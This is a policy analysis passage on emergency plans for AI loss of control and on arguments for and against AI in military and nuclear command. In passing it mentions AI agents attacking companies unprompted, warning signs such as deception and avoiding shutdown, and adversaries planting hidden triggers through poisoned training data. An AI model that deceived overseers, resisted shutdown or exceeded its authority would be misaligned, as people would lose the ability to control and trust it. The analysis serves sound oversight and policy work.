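Some planners doubt that governments will agree to slow AI development before a disaster frightens them. Harris and his brother Edouard, the company's other co-founder, expect an AI incident that kills people. In one example, 93 million people lose power for a month and two million die. They think Trump and Xi Jinping would agree to an immediate slowdown only after such an incident, and that the United States should therefore prepare the means to enforce one beforehand. Garton Ash (2026), in *Are we heading for an AI Hiroshima?*, cites a paper from the think tank Chatham House that also argues global coordination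 will require a major crisis. He fears that even a catastrophe wouldn't bring governments together enough.

If preventive measures become possible only after a disaster, someone will still have to manage that disaster. Some preparation would also help with both prevention and emergency response. IFP, a US policy institute, recommends that the government use its AI dialogue with China to develop shared guidelines and prepare verification measures. Officials who had done that work together would find it easier to negotiate a slowdown, and probably also to believe each other's warnings in an emergency.

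A ban on superintelligence would still need an emergency plan. The agency in the Sanders-Casar bill would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, so the sponsors evidently accept that someone might build one despite the ban. The agency's officials would have to find every copy, know who could order the destruction, and keep services that depend on the system running in the meantime.

The case for prevention is strongest for the four scenarios in which Stix and colleagues expected permanent catastrophe. In the other eight, a plan could make containment faster and cheaper. The objection is therefore a reason not to depend on a plan, but it would be a reason not to have one only if the plan made governments more willing to take risks, for example by letting ministers claim they had dealt with the problem. Gruetzemacher recommends resilience partly because he considers it more politically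 feasible than slowing AI down, and supporters of a halt have reason to fear that governments will choose resilience instead of a slowdown.

### Doubts about the threat

Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026), a hostile opinion piece that draws on Associated Press reports, recounts President Trump's more basic objection, made in response to Amodei's essay. "Whoever wins AI wins", Trump told a reporter on 13 September, adding that negative forces were bringing up things that would never happen. The next day he said the only control AI needed was a strong, smart president, and that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres which pleased only China. Vice President JD Vance called companies' pleas for regulation a Trojan horse.

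Vance's suspicion has some basis, since large companies can sometimes afford to comply with rules that would ruin smaller competitors. But a danger may be real even if a company has a self-interested motive for warning about it.

Kupor takes the risk more seriously than Trump's remarks suggest, but he puts most of the responsibility on companies. He said they must test their products before release and tell the government when problems arise. If they think they are releasing something harmful that they can't control, he said, they should take seriously their duties under existing law, including product liability. He also discussed having independent auditors report to company boards, with the government able to check compliance. This approach is close to the voluntary White House Accord of September 2026.

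The News International's *Scott Kupor reveals how the 'Super Intelligence' task force will push AI safety* reports that the task force will work with the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission. But legal experts have cautioned that lawmakers didn't write product-liability or anti-hacking laws with AI models in mind. For instance, if an AI agent breaks into a company that nobody told it to attack, it may be hard to say who committed an offence.

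Liability laws, however well drafted, also give a company too little reason to prevent the very largest disasters, because it can't pay out more than it is worth. And because lawsuits come after the harm, a court can make a company compensate a hospital for a week without its records but can't warn the hospital to print them beforehand.

There are sceptics outside government too. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* discusses two researchers whose warnings set off much of the September alarm. Jacob Coxon had just resigned from Anthropic, and his former colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade above 10 percent. The article criticises journalists for barely questioning such claims because they assumed the people building AI must know best. The criticism is fair when applied to Hubinger's estimate, which is one researcher's opinion.

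The case for planning requires only that an incident be plausible, however, so it doesn't depend on Hubinger's number. By the summer of 2026, agents had attacked real companies. Those attacks are poor evidence that extinction is likely, but they make a serious incident hard to dismiss. A plan tells officials what to do if the evidence appears, even if they don't expect the worst. A president who puts the chance at one in a thousand today could still want to know whom to call if a company reported that it couldn't stop its own agent.

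This is the only objection that could justify having no plan at all. If the emergency were truly impossible, spare power stations would be a waste, and an emergency shutdown power would only create the risk that someone might use it by mistake. But anyone less than certain of that still has reason to buy the cheap parts of a plan and to demand strong evidence before a shutdown. Kupor's task force seems to be moving that way. According to The News International, the task force intends to carry out a full risk assessment and secure federal contingency funding.

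### Looking in the wrong place

The journalist Sam Biddle also thinks the talk of rogue AI is overblown, but he wants more attention to military AI, whereas Trump wants fewer restrictions. In *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (The Intercept, 2026), Biddle compares the summer's incidents to a guided missile that veers off course after people launch it. He argues that observers attributed bad intentions to the software but gave only vague accounts of how a language model could end humanity. Meanwhile, few people were asking the same questions about the Department of Defense, even after CNN reported that US forces had prepared to intercept a Chinese ship because of a false report written with AI.

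Hayes (2026) writes in *What Actually Matters About AI Right Now* that "a machine was wrong, and human beings believed it." The AI researcher Timnit Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender made a similar argument in the Guardian, according to Slashdot's *Error-Prone AI Nearly Sparked World War Three Last Month* (2026). The Slashdot article notes that nobody had independently verified the ship story, but Gebru and Bender's argument doesn't depend on it. Both had opposed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause because, they said, it ignored the ways people were already misusing AI.

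The Contrarian's *The Other AIs* adds that discussing what AI might decide to do suits the companies making it, because it draws attention away from what they are choosing to do with it now. Lennard (2026) argues in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that the choice between AI apocalypse and AI redemption leaves out data centres and "AI war machines".

It is hard to tell whether concern about loss of control crowds out concern about AI in military command. Amodei's essay opens with loss of control, misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and economic disruption, and a commander who believes a faulty report doesn't fit neatly under any of these. But the Institute for Security and Technology has published both a warning scale for loss of control and a study of AI in nuclear command, so the same people can evidently work on both.

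The objection does expose a gap in the emergency plans. RAND's definition of loss of control covers only autonomous systems that people fail to constrain. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues list seven warning signs, including deception and avoiding shutdown. A chatbot that gives a wrong answer and then waits for the next question may show none of these signs, so even a well-run emergency unit might never hear about it. But a ban on superintelligence or a pause in development wouldn't solve this problem either, since the armed forces could keep using the chatbots they already have. Biddle's argument is therefore a reason not to treat rogue AI as the whole problem, whether one favors emergency plans, a ban or a pause.

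Gruetzemacher's mildest class of measures includes using other AI systems against one that has escaped control, and a government might well also use AI to look for signs of loss of control. If that software wrongly reported a runaway agent and a minister believed the report, the resulting shutdown could cut hospitals off from their network. A plan should therefore require a person to check the original logs before anyone orders a shutdown, and that person needs to be able to read them without the software's help.

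## The case for AI in military command and control

Advocates of the military software that worries Biddle mostly want it to do the reading, sorting and drafting that headquarters staff already do by hand, while officers keep making the decisions. They want this help because sensors deliver more data than a staff can read and some weapons arrive within minutes. The strength of their case depends on the job, because staff have far more time to correct a mistake about spare parts than one about a missile.

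### Six jobs for the software

The main American example is the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir builds for the US Department of Defense, now also called the Department of War. It began in 2017 as a project to find objects in drone footage and has grown into a full command platform. Palantir says it takes in data from more than 150 sources, including satellite images, radar and intercepted signals (Tom's Hardware, *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*). It combines them in one display for analysts and planning staff. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (Executive Gov, *Cameron Stanley*, 2026). People who have to switch between ten systems lose time and can miss connections.

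Maven also spots possible threats. Programs trained on millions of labelled images draw yellow boxes around potential targets and blue outlines around friendly forces and areas where strikes are forbidden. Analysts decide what the boxes contain. In missile warning, the software uses radar and infrared data to estimate whether an object is a missile or something harmless, such as space debris or reflected sunlight. Warning officers must then confirm the result. Hays (2026) notes in *On the Precipice* that the US Missile Defense Agency has experimented with using AI to pick out missile trajectories in cluttered surroundings.

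Software that drafts courses of action is newer. In a Pentagon project called Agent Network, AI agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn their findings into options within seconds, according to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. The commander chooses among the options, and the department says the agents do not autonomously select or strike targets. The case for using AI this way depends on its drafts being about as good as a human staff's, which trials have begun to test.

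One Maven tool takes a list of targets and proposes a munition and an aircraft or launcher for each. Officers decide whether to use the proposal. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, who headed the agency then overseeing Maven, said it could generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. Using Maven, about 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps reportedly matched the output of a 2,000-person targeting cell from the Iraq war. These claims may not describe the same work, but if 20 people had to review 1,000 recommendations an hour, each recommendation would get an average of 72 seconds of one person's attention.

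Routing orders is harder for people to supervise. Major General Ty Neuman of Air Force Global Strike Command, which runs US nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, proposed using AI for this at a symposium covered in TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal* (2025). The software would assess the available communication paths and pick the fastest and most secure one for sending the president's order to the forces. Neuman said a human operator couldn't tell which paths an enemy had compromised. If so, the operator couldn't properly check the software's choice either, and the crews receiving the order would act on whatever arrived.

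Logistics is the easiest use of AI to defend. The Defense Logistics Agency supports $55 billion to $60 billion of supply-chain activity a year, and some weapon parts take two to five years to obtain, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Officials Detail Push to Make Data Ready for Mission AI* (2026). The agency wants software to predict shortages from its supply records so that buyers can order earlier. Stanley said the war with Iran in 2026 had also shown that the department needed better information about its munitions stocks. Users now apply Maven to supply and readiness data. A bad forecast can waste money or leave a unit short of supplies, but buyers will often have months to notice the error.

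### The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy

The Department of War (2026) made rapid adoption of AI official policy in a memorandum of 9 January. The memorandum was one of three issued that day, and Secretary Pete Hegseth followed them with a speech on 12 January, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). Hegseth ordered the department to become an "AI-first" fighting force and set up seven projects, each with a single accountable leader and monthly progress reports.

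Three of the projects concern warfighting. Agent Network covers battle management and decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", where the kill chain is the steps from finding a target to striking it. Swarm Forge pairs elite units with technology companies to try out ways of fighting with and against AI. Ender's Foundry develops simulations to help forces stay ahead of enemies who use AI. Two other projects concern intelligence. Open Arsenal aims to turn technical intelligence into weapons within hours, and Project Grant aims to make deterrence more dynamic. The remaining two, GenAI.mil and Enterprise Agents, bring AI models and agents to the wider workforce.

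Hegseth wants the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of public release. A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive requirements not set by statute, and testing and certification are among the areas he wants cleared of "blockers". He also ordered that contracts for AI services permit "any lawful use", a demand central to the Pentagon's later dispute with Anthropic. The department has promised rigorous testing for Agent Network, but the 30-day target leaves testers little time unless companies provide their models before release.

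These orders rest on the judgement that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here presumably means how closely a system's behaviour matches what its users intend. Hegseth estimates neither risk, and he applies the judgement to the whole department, although the balance of risks must be different for a supply forecast and a list of strike options. He asks for measures of deployment speed, operational cycle time, usage and mission impact, but does not specifically ask for error rates, though a measure of mission impact could include them.

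GenAI.mil, a portal to commercial AI models, has spread fastest. Before the Pentagon launched it in December 2025, perhaps 80,000 people in the department used AI, Cameron Stanley said. The portal passed a million users within two months (MeriTalk, *DOD Adds ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*, 2026), and by July it had 1.7 million users and more than 100,000 custom agents (Edwards, *Cameron Stanley*, 2026). It now offers ChatGPT and Grok as well as Google's Gemini (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*, 2026). In September, Graham reported more than 2 million users in one week, the highest figure so far (*GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, 2026). Harper put the number of "power users" at about half a million (*GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*, 2026).

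That growth is weak evidence of use in command. BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* reports that early users praised the portal for writing memos, slides and award paperwork, and that some doubted it could do much more.

The Maven Smart System had more than 20,000 active users in March 2026, and more than 100,000 personnel were using it by September, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). In October, the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026). *US Marine Corps opens Maven to all units* (UA.News) reports that the Marines had already replaced their manual procedure for situation reports with a Maven application.

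### Speed

After a warning of nuclear attack, a US president would have tens of minutes at best to choose a response. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said in 2024 that he would like to answer a president's request for options in a couple of minutes instead of a couple of hours. In conventional war, the argument for AI is more about volume. US officials said their forces used the AI system Maven to identify and strike more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours of the war with Iran, and that it processes about 6 million pages of text a day.

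Army staff also report large time savings. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* reports that one agent cut a cyber task from 100 hours to 15, and another tool cut a reporting process from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. The officer whose team built both tools supplied the figures, which do not measure accuracy.

Faster staff work improves a decision only if staff work was causing the delay, the output needs little checking, and the commander keeps the time saved. Suppose, hypothetically, that a commander has 15 minutes to respond to a launch warning. Sensors need five minutes to confirm the launch and the staff need six to prepare options, so the commander has four minutes to decide. Software that prepares the options in one minute would give the commander nine. But if the staff then need five minutes to check the software's work, the commander again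 has only four.

In Cotton's example, AI gives a president options sooner, which could leave more time to think. Hegseth mostly wants speed so that US forces can act faster than an enemy. Commanders can't use the same minutes both to think longer and to act sooner, and the Iran figures are evidence only of faster strikes. The figures also don't show how many of the 2,000 targets were what Maven's users thought they were.

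### Fewer mistakes by tired people

People who watch radar returns or drone video for hours will probably lose concentration, while software doesn't tire. Some of the work is too hard even for a rested person. Hays points out that early US missile-warning radars already relied on automatic processing to find possible launches among cluttered returns, because unaided operators couldn't do it.

AI will reduce errors overall only if it makes fewer mistakes than people do on wartime data, which an enemy will try to corrupt, or at least makes different mistakes that people can catch. The error rate also depends on how people and AI divide the work. Suppose an officer and a program each miss 5 percent of real threats, independently of each other. If both examine everything, together they miss only one threat in 400. If the officer examines only what the program marks, they miss almost 10 percent,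 about twice what the officer would miss alone.

An officer who has to confirm every alarm will stop some of the program's false alarms, which is valuable in nuclear warning, where a false alarm could start a war. However, the officer needs separate evidence. Neuman argued for keeping a human in the loop because AI is only as good as its data and corrupted data might go unnoticed, but a person looking at the same data may not notice the corruption either.

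### Communications under attack

Nuclear command has to deliver the president's orders under any conditions, so an attacker would try to cut the president off from the forces by jamming, forged signals, cyberattack or physical destruction. Hays thinks AI could detect such disruption and reroute messages faster than human operators. Colonel Ryan Rose of the US Space Force also suggested using AI to predict maintenance needs, so that equipment is less likely to fail unexpectedly.

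The strongest argument for AI in nuclear command is probably that it could help orders get through after an attack. A president who trusts that they will get through has less need to launch before the warheads land.

Using AI to reroute messages works only if some communication links survive, along with the computers that run the AI. The AI must also remove more weaknesses than it adds. Hays warns that it gives attackers new targets, including its training data. He also warns that automatic rerouting could accidentally leave out a key decision-maker, shifting authority to someone else without anyone deciding that it should.

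The Army's experience with network defence illustrates how much independence such software might need. Army Cyber Command began building a workforce of AI agents in April 2026. *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (MeriTalk, 2026) reports that the command's leader, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said in October that a human was still in the loop for all the agents' work, but that his staff were gradually deciding which tasks the agents could do alone. In a real attack, waiting for approval could take away much of the speed that makes the agents useful. The survival argument is therefore partly an argument for letting software act first and having people review its actions afterwards.

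### Falling behind China

On 23 September 2026, hours before China's president, Xi Jinping, was due to arrive in the United States, Stanley rejected calls to slow AI development. He said that any technology has risks but that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach", according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*. Neuman had said at the 2025 symposium that US forces would lose if they didn't consider AI. The US military is adopting AI so quickly partly because it fears falling behind China and other rivals, according to Ynetnews, which relayed reporting by CNN.

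The argument assumes that China is putting AI into its own command networks, that this will make its forces more effective, and that an early start matters more than careful testing. The first assumption is reasonable, as Hays tells US planners to expect increasingly sophisticated AI in both Chinese and Russian nuclear command. But Hegseth's memorandum refers to adversaries in general, without naming China, and claims that the United States already leads them. That makes it harder to justify skipping tests to catch up.

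NATO also acquired a version of Maven in March 2025. The purchase is evidence that the alliance wants the software's functions, but it doesn't show how well they work or whether they belong in nuclear command.

Stanley's comparison with disarmament was also an objection to slowing AI development, not to restricting particular military uses. A country could develop frontier AI as fast as possible and still keep it out of missile warning, just as it could use AI heavily in logistics and very little in targeting. To justify a particular use, advocates need to explain what an enemy would gain if US forces did without it. They have a plausible answer for routing orders under attack, but a rival's ability to process paperwork faster is a poor reason to automate a warning centre.

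### What officers and Hays propose for nuclear forces

US officers who favour AI in the nuclear command network (NC3) would not let it decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Lieutenant General Andrew Gebara, the Air Force's deputy chief of staff for nuclear matters, said at the symposium that a human, the president, would always make that decision. Cotton said his headquarters would never have a machine like the one in the 1983 film *WarGames*, which takes over nuclear war planning. He wanted AI to process intelligence, track the state of his forces and help with planning.

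This leaves a wide range of possible uses between maintenance and the launch decision. According to Hays, the United States has made no explicit policy decision to put AI into the critical decision points of NC3. Congress did state as policy, in the defence authorisation law for 2025, that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the checks that an order is genuine and the requirement for deliberate human action to carry it out.

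Hays, a former Pentagon space policy adviser writing for the Federation of American Scientists, supports more AI in NC3 but wants to limit what it does. He sorts possible uses by risk:

| Risk | Examples |
|---|---|
| High | Launching without human authorisation; opaque models that drive launch-on-warning decisions; crisis advice that leaders treat as authoritative under time pressure |
| Medium | Rerouting communications; help with targeting or allocating forces; choosing which information leaders see first |
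| Low | Monitoring equipment; predicting maintenance; simulating an adversary in training |

The high-risk uses include advice, even when a person makes the final decision. On this scale, Gebara's assurance about the president rules out only the most extreme use. Neuman's routing proposal would be medium risk, and Rose's maintenance proposal would be low risk. Cotton's tools for leaders in "time-sensitive scenarios" could be medium or high risk, depending on how much their users defer to them.

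The first of Hays's six recommendations is to put resilience and redundancy ahead of speed, which is almost the reverse of Hegseth's priority. He cites the US cruiser *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, as an example of what can happen when people have too little time to deliberate. Some nuclear safeguards are slow on purpose. Most US nuclear weapons have electronic locks that require valid codes before anyone can arm them, and the delay allows a final human check. An AI system designed to remove delays could weaken that protection.

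Hays also wants systems whose reasoning commanders can follow and independent auditors can test. He considers a nominal human in the loop inadequate, since oversight often breaks down under time pressure. He suggests that a display could set out the trade-offs between scenarios and leave room for diplomacy, instead of asking leaders for a yes or no. He recommends protecting the AI against deliberate manipulation and preparing for rival countries' AI systems to react to one another.

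The last proposal is to use AI for nuclear planning and for assessing damage after an attack. Software could combine satellite, radar and signals data to estimate which submarines, missiles and communication links had survived. This could be very valuable, because many of the people and sensors that normally supply this information might be gone. But nobody can fully test the software under those conditions, and if it wrongly reported that few weapons were left, it could push a president to launch them before an enemy destroyed them.

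## The case for limiting AI in command and control, or keeping it out

Some critics of the Pentagon's approach accept AI for certain jobs in a command network and would bar it from others, much as Hays does with his levels of risk. The rest want to keep AI out of any decision to use force, or out of nuclear command entirely. The difference is hard to see in public debate, which divides people into pro-AI and anti-AI camps. Participants criticised this division at a roundtable described in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026).

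The dispute over AI in command and control is about uses that fall between routine office software and the decision to launch nuclear weapons. Almost nobody wants a headquarters with no AI at all. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Lin (2025) points out that people in nuclear command almost certainly use autocomplete when they write reports, which is uncontroversial. He also knows of no serious proposal to let a computer decide whether to launch.

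### A test for each function

Herbert Lin, a security researcher at Stanford University, lists six conditions that make a use of AI in nuclear forces less risky. The first three are that mistakes would do little harm, that companies already do something similar that the armed forces can learn from, and that people have time to review the output. The other three are that someone can establish whether the output was right, that the rest of the system still works if the AI fails, and that people have an independent way to prevent the worst consequences of an error.

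Predicting when a part will wear out does well on all six. Planners have time to check each target if they choose it before a war, but not if they choose it during an attack. Lin also thinks AI is better suited to optimisation, where people can measure the result, than to recommending courses of action, which often depends on judgement.

He says the six conditions have no common scale, so policymakers should look at how many a proposed use meets. That count could mislead them. Neuman's proposal to have AI route the president's orders would meet at least three conditions, because commercial networks already reroute traffic automatically, a message either arrives or doesn't, and engineers can keep a manual route in reserve. Yet a mistake could be catastrophic, and nobody would have time to catch it. Where the stakes are that high, requiring all the other conditions would be safer than counting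 how many are met.

Whether people can reverse an error also depends on the forces that the AI supports. A country that plans to launch its missiles on warning, before an attack destroys them, has only minutes to discover that the warning was false. Lin notes that giving up vulnerable silo-based missiles would reduce this danger, whatever software the warning centre used.

The six conditions cover only a country's own systems and leave out how a rival might react. Software that reliably found an enemy's submarines could still make war more likely, because the enemy might fire first for fear of losing its missiles. Lin discusses this risk separately and doubts that a treaty could remove it, because inspectors can't tell what a computer is doing without seeing the code it actually runs.

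### Two prohibitions and many open questions

Michael Depp and Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (2024) that AI could make nuclear war less likely by improving early warning and making retaliation after an attack more certain. They wanted the United States to explicitly rule out two uses.

A "dead hand" is a system with a standing order to launch. The Soviet Union reportedly built one called Perimeter in the 1980s. If its sensors detected a nuclear attack and no signal came from senior commanders within a set time, it would pass launch authority to a relatively junior officer. It was meant to give leaders longer to deliberate, since they knew retaliation was certain. Perimeter left the final step to a person, so having a human in the loop would not make such a system safe.

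The other is putting nuclear weapons on drones that can return to base. Unlike a missile, a drone bomber can be sent out without a decision to strike. While on patrol, the weapon would be far from any person and would depend on a communications link. In 2017, a small US Army drone flew more than 600 miles, from Arizona to Denver, after its operators lost contact with it.

For everything else, Depp and Scharre mostly asked questions. May an officer pass an algorithm's recommendation to the president without first understanding the data? Should people see the raw data? Wording also matters. A program that detects fuel going into a missile could report "fueling" or "preparing to launch", but the second phrase is a conclusion that the program may have no basis for.

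In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) judged that nuclear uses of AI were "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which was concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. Some nuclear work continued, such as cybersecurity for NC3. They welcomed China's agreement with the United States in November 2024 that humans must control nuclear weapons, but thought much work remained. If their assessment is right, AI may influence nuclear decisions mainly through ordinary intelligence and planning software, which their two prohibitions don't cover.

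### How an error crosses the line

In *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, a subsystem analysis from the Institute for Security and Technology, Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025) show why limits on individual functions are hard to maintain. They examine the three subsystems where Mishra thinks greater use of AI is most likely and most risky: strategic warning, decision support and adaptive targeting. They expect AI to be used mainly for warning and decision support.

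Each subsystem relies on the others. If the warning software reports a launch that never happened, the decision-support software will analyse it, and the targeting software may move the supposed launch site up the target list. AI's mistakes could therefore still affect that list if AI were barred from targeting but allowed in warning. Most NC3 systems also serve conventional forces, so a rule that applied only to nuclear equipment would be hard to write.

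The main American safeguard is that an alert requires detection by at least two independent sensor systems, such as satellites and ground radars. AI could weaken this safeguard if one program interpreted the data from both. Suppose, using invented figures, that each sensor system wrongly reports an attack in one out of 1,000 ambiguous events. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong in one event out of a million. But if a single program interprets both systems' data and wrongly reports an attack in one event out of 10,000, false alarms become at least 100 times more frequent. Depp and Scharre suggested using two AI systems with different algorithms and training data. That would help, though both might share mistaken assumptions about what a real attack looks like.

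Limits can also weaken as people find new uses for approved software. A headquarters that bought a program to sort satellite images could later use it to choose which images a commander sees first. The Federation of American Scientists recommends "firebreaks" that would prevent a support tool from being used in a decision role without new review, testing and authorisation.

### The proposed risk assessment framework

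The Federation of American Scientists has also published *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons*, which proposes three kinds of test for AI before it enters nuclear systems. The paper treats modelling how warheads age as lower risk than early warning or decision support.

The first test measures how often a model confidently produces false information under realistic conditions, with data like those it would handle in service, some of it highly sensitive. The second checks whether operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure still question the software. In the third, testers attack the software and observe how it and its operators respond.

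Testing the operators is particularly useful, because a program that scores well on its own may do badly when an exhausted officer is using it. Participants at the federation's roundtable also warned that AI models are "spiky", very good at some tasks and unexpectedly poor at others. Passing a test for one function would therefore be little evidence that a model can perform another.

Five defence and nuclear bodies, including Strategic Command and the research agency DARPA, would write the framework. Strategic Command and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office would then apply it. But the proposal sets no pass mark, and the AI office's head, Cameron Stanley, is one of the Pentagon's leading advocates of rapid adoption. An independent body with the power to reject a system would make the tests more credible.

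### The CSIS debate

On 24 January 2025, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, held a formal debate on whether the United States should rely more on AI to improve decision-making in NC3. Sarah Mineiro, founder of the company Tanagra Enterprises, spoke for the motion and Scharre spoke against it (*PONI Live Debate*, 2025).

Mineiro would allow AI almost everywhere in NC3 except to release nuclear weapons automatically without human oversight, though she said she was probably exaggerating her position a little for the debate. She argued that AI was already present throughout the network, from chip design to processing missile-warning data. She also argued that faster analysis would give a president more time to think, and that AI could improve planning and exercises before any crisis.

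Scharre replied that AI that is right 80 or 90 percent of the time is good enough for many jobs, but not for nuclear command. He argued that keeping a human in the loop would not solve the problem. In 2003, American crews were nominally in control of Patriot air-defence systems that shot down two friendly aircraft, but they didn't understand the automation. He also doubted that AI would save time if leaders then had to decide whether to trust it.

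Both made concessions. Mineiro said AI became less appropriate the closer it came to the decision, and she did not want generative AI to help devise the response to an attack. Scharre accepted autopilots and software that identifies mobile missile launchers, but thought that using AI to predict a surprise attack would be "a terrible application". He would give machines tasks with plenty of data and an agreed measure of success, and leave tasks that are new or depend on context to people.

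They still disagreed about software that interprets warnings during a real crisis. Scharre was stricter on this point than in his article with Depp, which listed better early warning among AI's benefits. He may have been stricter partly because he was opposing a motion. Even so, his speech contains most of the case for keeping AI out of nuclear decisions.

### Too few real crises to learn from

AI learns from examples, and there is no record of a nuclear war to train it on. Scharre noted that developers of self-driving cars could improve them on real roads, but the cars had accidents along the way, which would be unacceptable in nuclear command. AI used there might also seem reliable for years in peacetime and then fail in its first real crisis.

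In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov was alerted that five American missiles were on their way. He judged the alert a malfunction, partly because he expected a surprise attack to involve far more missiles and partly because he knew the satellite warning system was new. Lin adds the American false alarm of 1979, when someone loaded a training tape into a live warning computer. He thinks an AI system combining all the sensor data would almost certainly have classified the data as a real attack, since a realistic tape contains the data the sensors would produce in one.

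Mineiro accepted that the data were limited, but said AI's role was to recognise patterns and calculate flight paths. That is a good answer for tracking, because missile tests and space launches provide real examples, but it doesn't help with deciding what a launch means.

Robert Peters of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, would use AI for that kind of judgement. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, Peters (2026) wants models of Chinese leaders and strategy to estimate how China would react to American strikes, as one input for commanders. In his invented example, the model puts the chance of a nuclear response to a conventional strike on a Chinese naval base at 12 percent. He argues that if AI predicts such reactions better than people do, it would be irresponsible not to use it. But analysts would need many comparable wars to learn whether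 12 percent was more accurate than 3 percent. Human advisers' estimates have the same problem, though people may be less likely to notice it when a computer gives a precise figure.

### Opaque reasoning and hidden manipulation

When conventional software fails, engineers can usually work out why afterwards. Scharre gave the example of the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. In a neural network, the type of program behind most current AI, the reasons for a failure are spread across a vast set of numbers that people can't read. A chatbot can explain its answer, but the explanation may not give the real reason. Scharre said he would change his view if people could really understand how an AI worked, but he thought such AI was a long way off.

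Mineiro replied that whoever makes the decision remains accountable. When the moderator asked whether investigators could always trace who was responsible for the information behind it, she said they could not. A better reply is that opacity does little harm when people can check the result directly. An analyst can check a supposed missile launcher by looking at the picture, without knowing how the program found it, but nobody can check a forecast of an enemy's intentions that way.

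Enemies could also feed the software false signals, or corrupt its training data so that it behaves normally until they trigger a hidden flaw. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, counters that modern militaries test their systems strictly and want them to work. Concern about validating AI has already slowed its adoption by US forces. But Hegseth wants fewer testing delays, and a flaw designed to stay hidden might pass the tests anyway. Independent sensors and people who can work without the software offer better protection than testing.

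### False confidence passed upward

Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who directed the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, worries about nuclear commanders using AI without knowing it. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), he warns that intelligence, conventional weapons and planning systems will all contain AI, and that small errors could build up as information moves between them.

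Suppose a program estimates an 80 percent chance that crews are fuelling a missile, and half of such fuellings lead to a launch. The chance of a launch is then 40 percent. If a second program summarises this as "preparing to launch" and leaves out the figures, a third may draft options as though the launch were certain. The president would then receive a confident report, even if no one had lied or broken a rule.

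Tracing an error afterwards may be impossible. Hehir (2026), in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, reports that the Department of War said it could not determine whether AI had been used in 2024 strikes in Iraq that killed civilians.

Advocates can reply that human staffs also drop caveats, and Shanahan accepts that some of these effects may differ little from what happened before AI. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* adds that people tend to trust a new technology too much at first, but that experience can correct this. It probably will in logistics, where users soon learn which forecasts were wrong, but nuclear crises are too rare to provide that experience.

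Even so, Shanahan does not want to halt adoption. He wants staff to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments used for nuclear options, and he would consider outright bans where the combined risks proved too great. His argument therefore supports disclosure and limits at least as well as it supports keeping AI out.

### Pressure to remove the human

Once software works faster than the officer who checks it, the check starts to seem like the cause of delay. A country that trusted its warning software might cut the number of watch officers, leaving no one to judge an alarm false, as Petrov did. Faster conventional war could also push leaders towards launching nuclear weapons on warning of an attack, or giving commanders authority in advance to launch them.

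Officers may remain in the decision process but have less influence over it. Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, fears in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) that commanders under pressure will choose from options generated by an algorithm and miss more creative solutions. He considers a human in the loop necessary but insufficient, and wants regular reporting, independent audits and automatic blocks on AI actions that could lead to nuclear escalation. A panellist at the federation's roundtable argued that slow responses can calm a crisis because they leave time for diplomacy.

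Hehir, who works for the Future of Life Institute, makes a similar argument about conventional war. She says operators in Gaza spent only seconds approving targets that AI had identified, and she wants binding rules that require meaningful human control. But removing AI would not prevent mistakes like the bombing of a school in Minab, Iran, which she also cites. The bombing killed nearly 200 people, and she acknowledges that observers have blamed it mainly on human error.

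The advocates' best reply is that leaders want to keep control of escalation and so have little reason to hand it to a machine. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, this depends on how sure a country is that it could retaliate after an attack. A country that is confident it could retaliate can wait for people to check, while one that fears losing its weapons is more likely to automate dangerously. This is reassuring about the United States, which has missile submarines, but less so about weaker nuclear powers. It also complicates Scharre's approval of software that tracks mobile launchers, because the better the software works, the more reason the countries that own the launchers have to automate.

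### The three positions by function

The table gives a typical answer from each position, but individual writers differ, as Mineiro does on devising the response to an attack. In the table, "Exclude" means keeping AI out of everything that informs or carries out a decision to use force.

| Function | Adopt | Limit | Exclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance and supply | Yes | Yes, as a place to gain experience | Yes, if kept separate from decisions on force |
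| War planning in peacetime | Yes | Yes, with time for full review | No |
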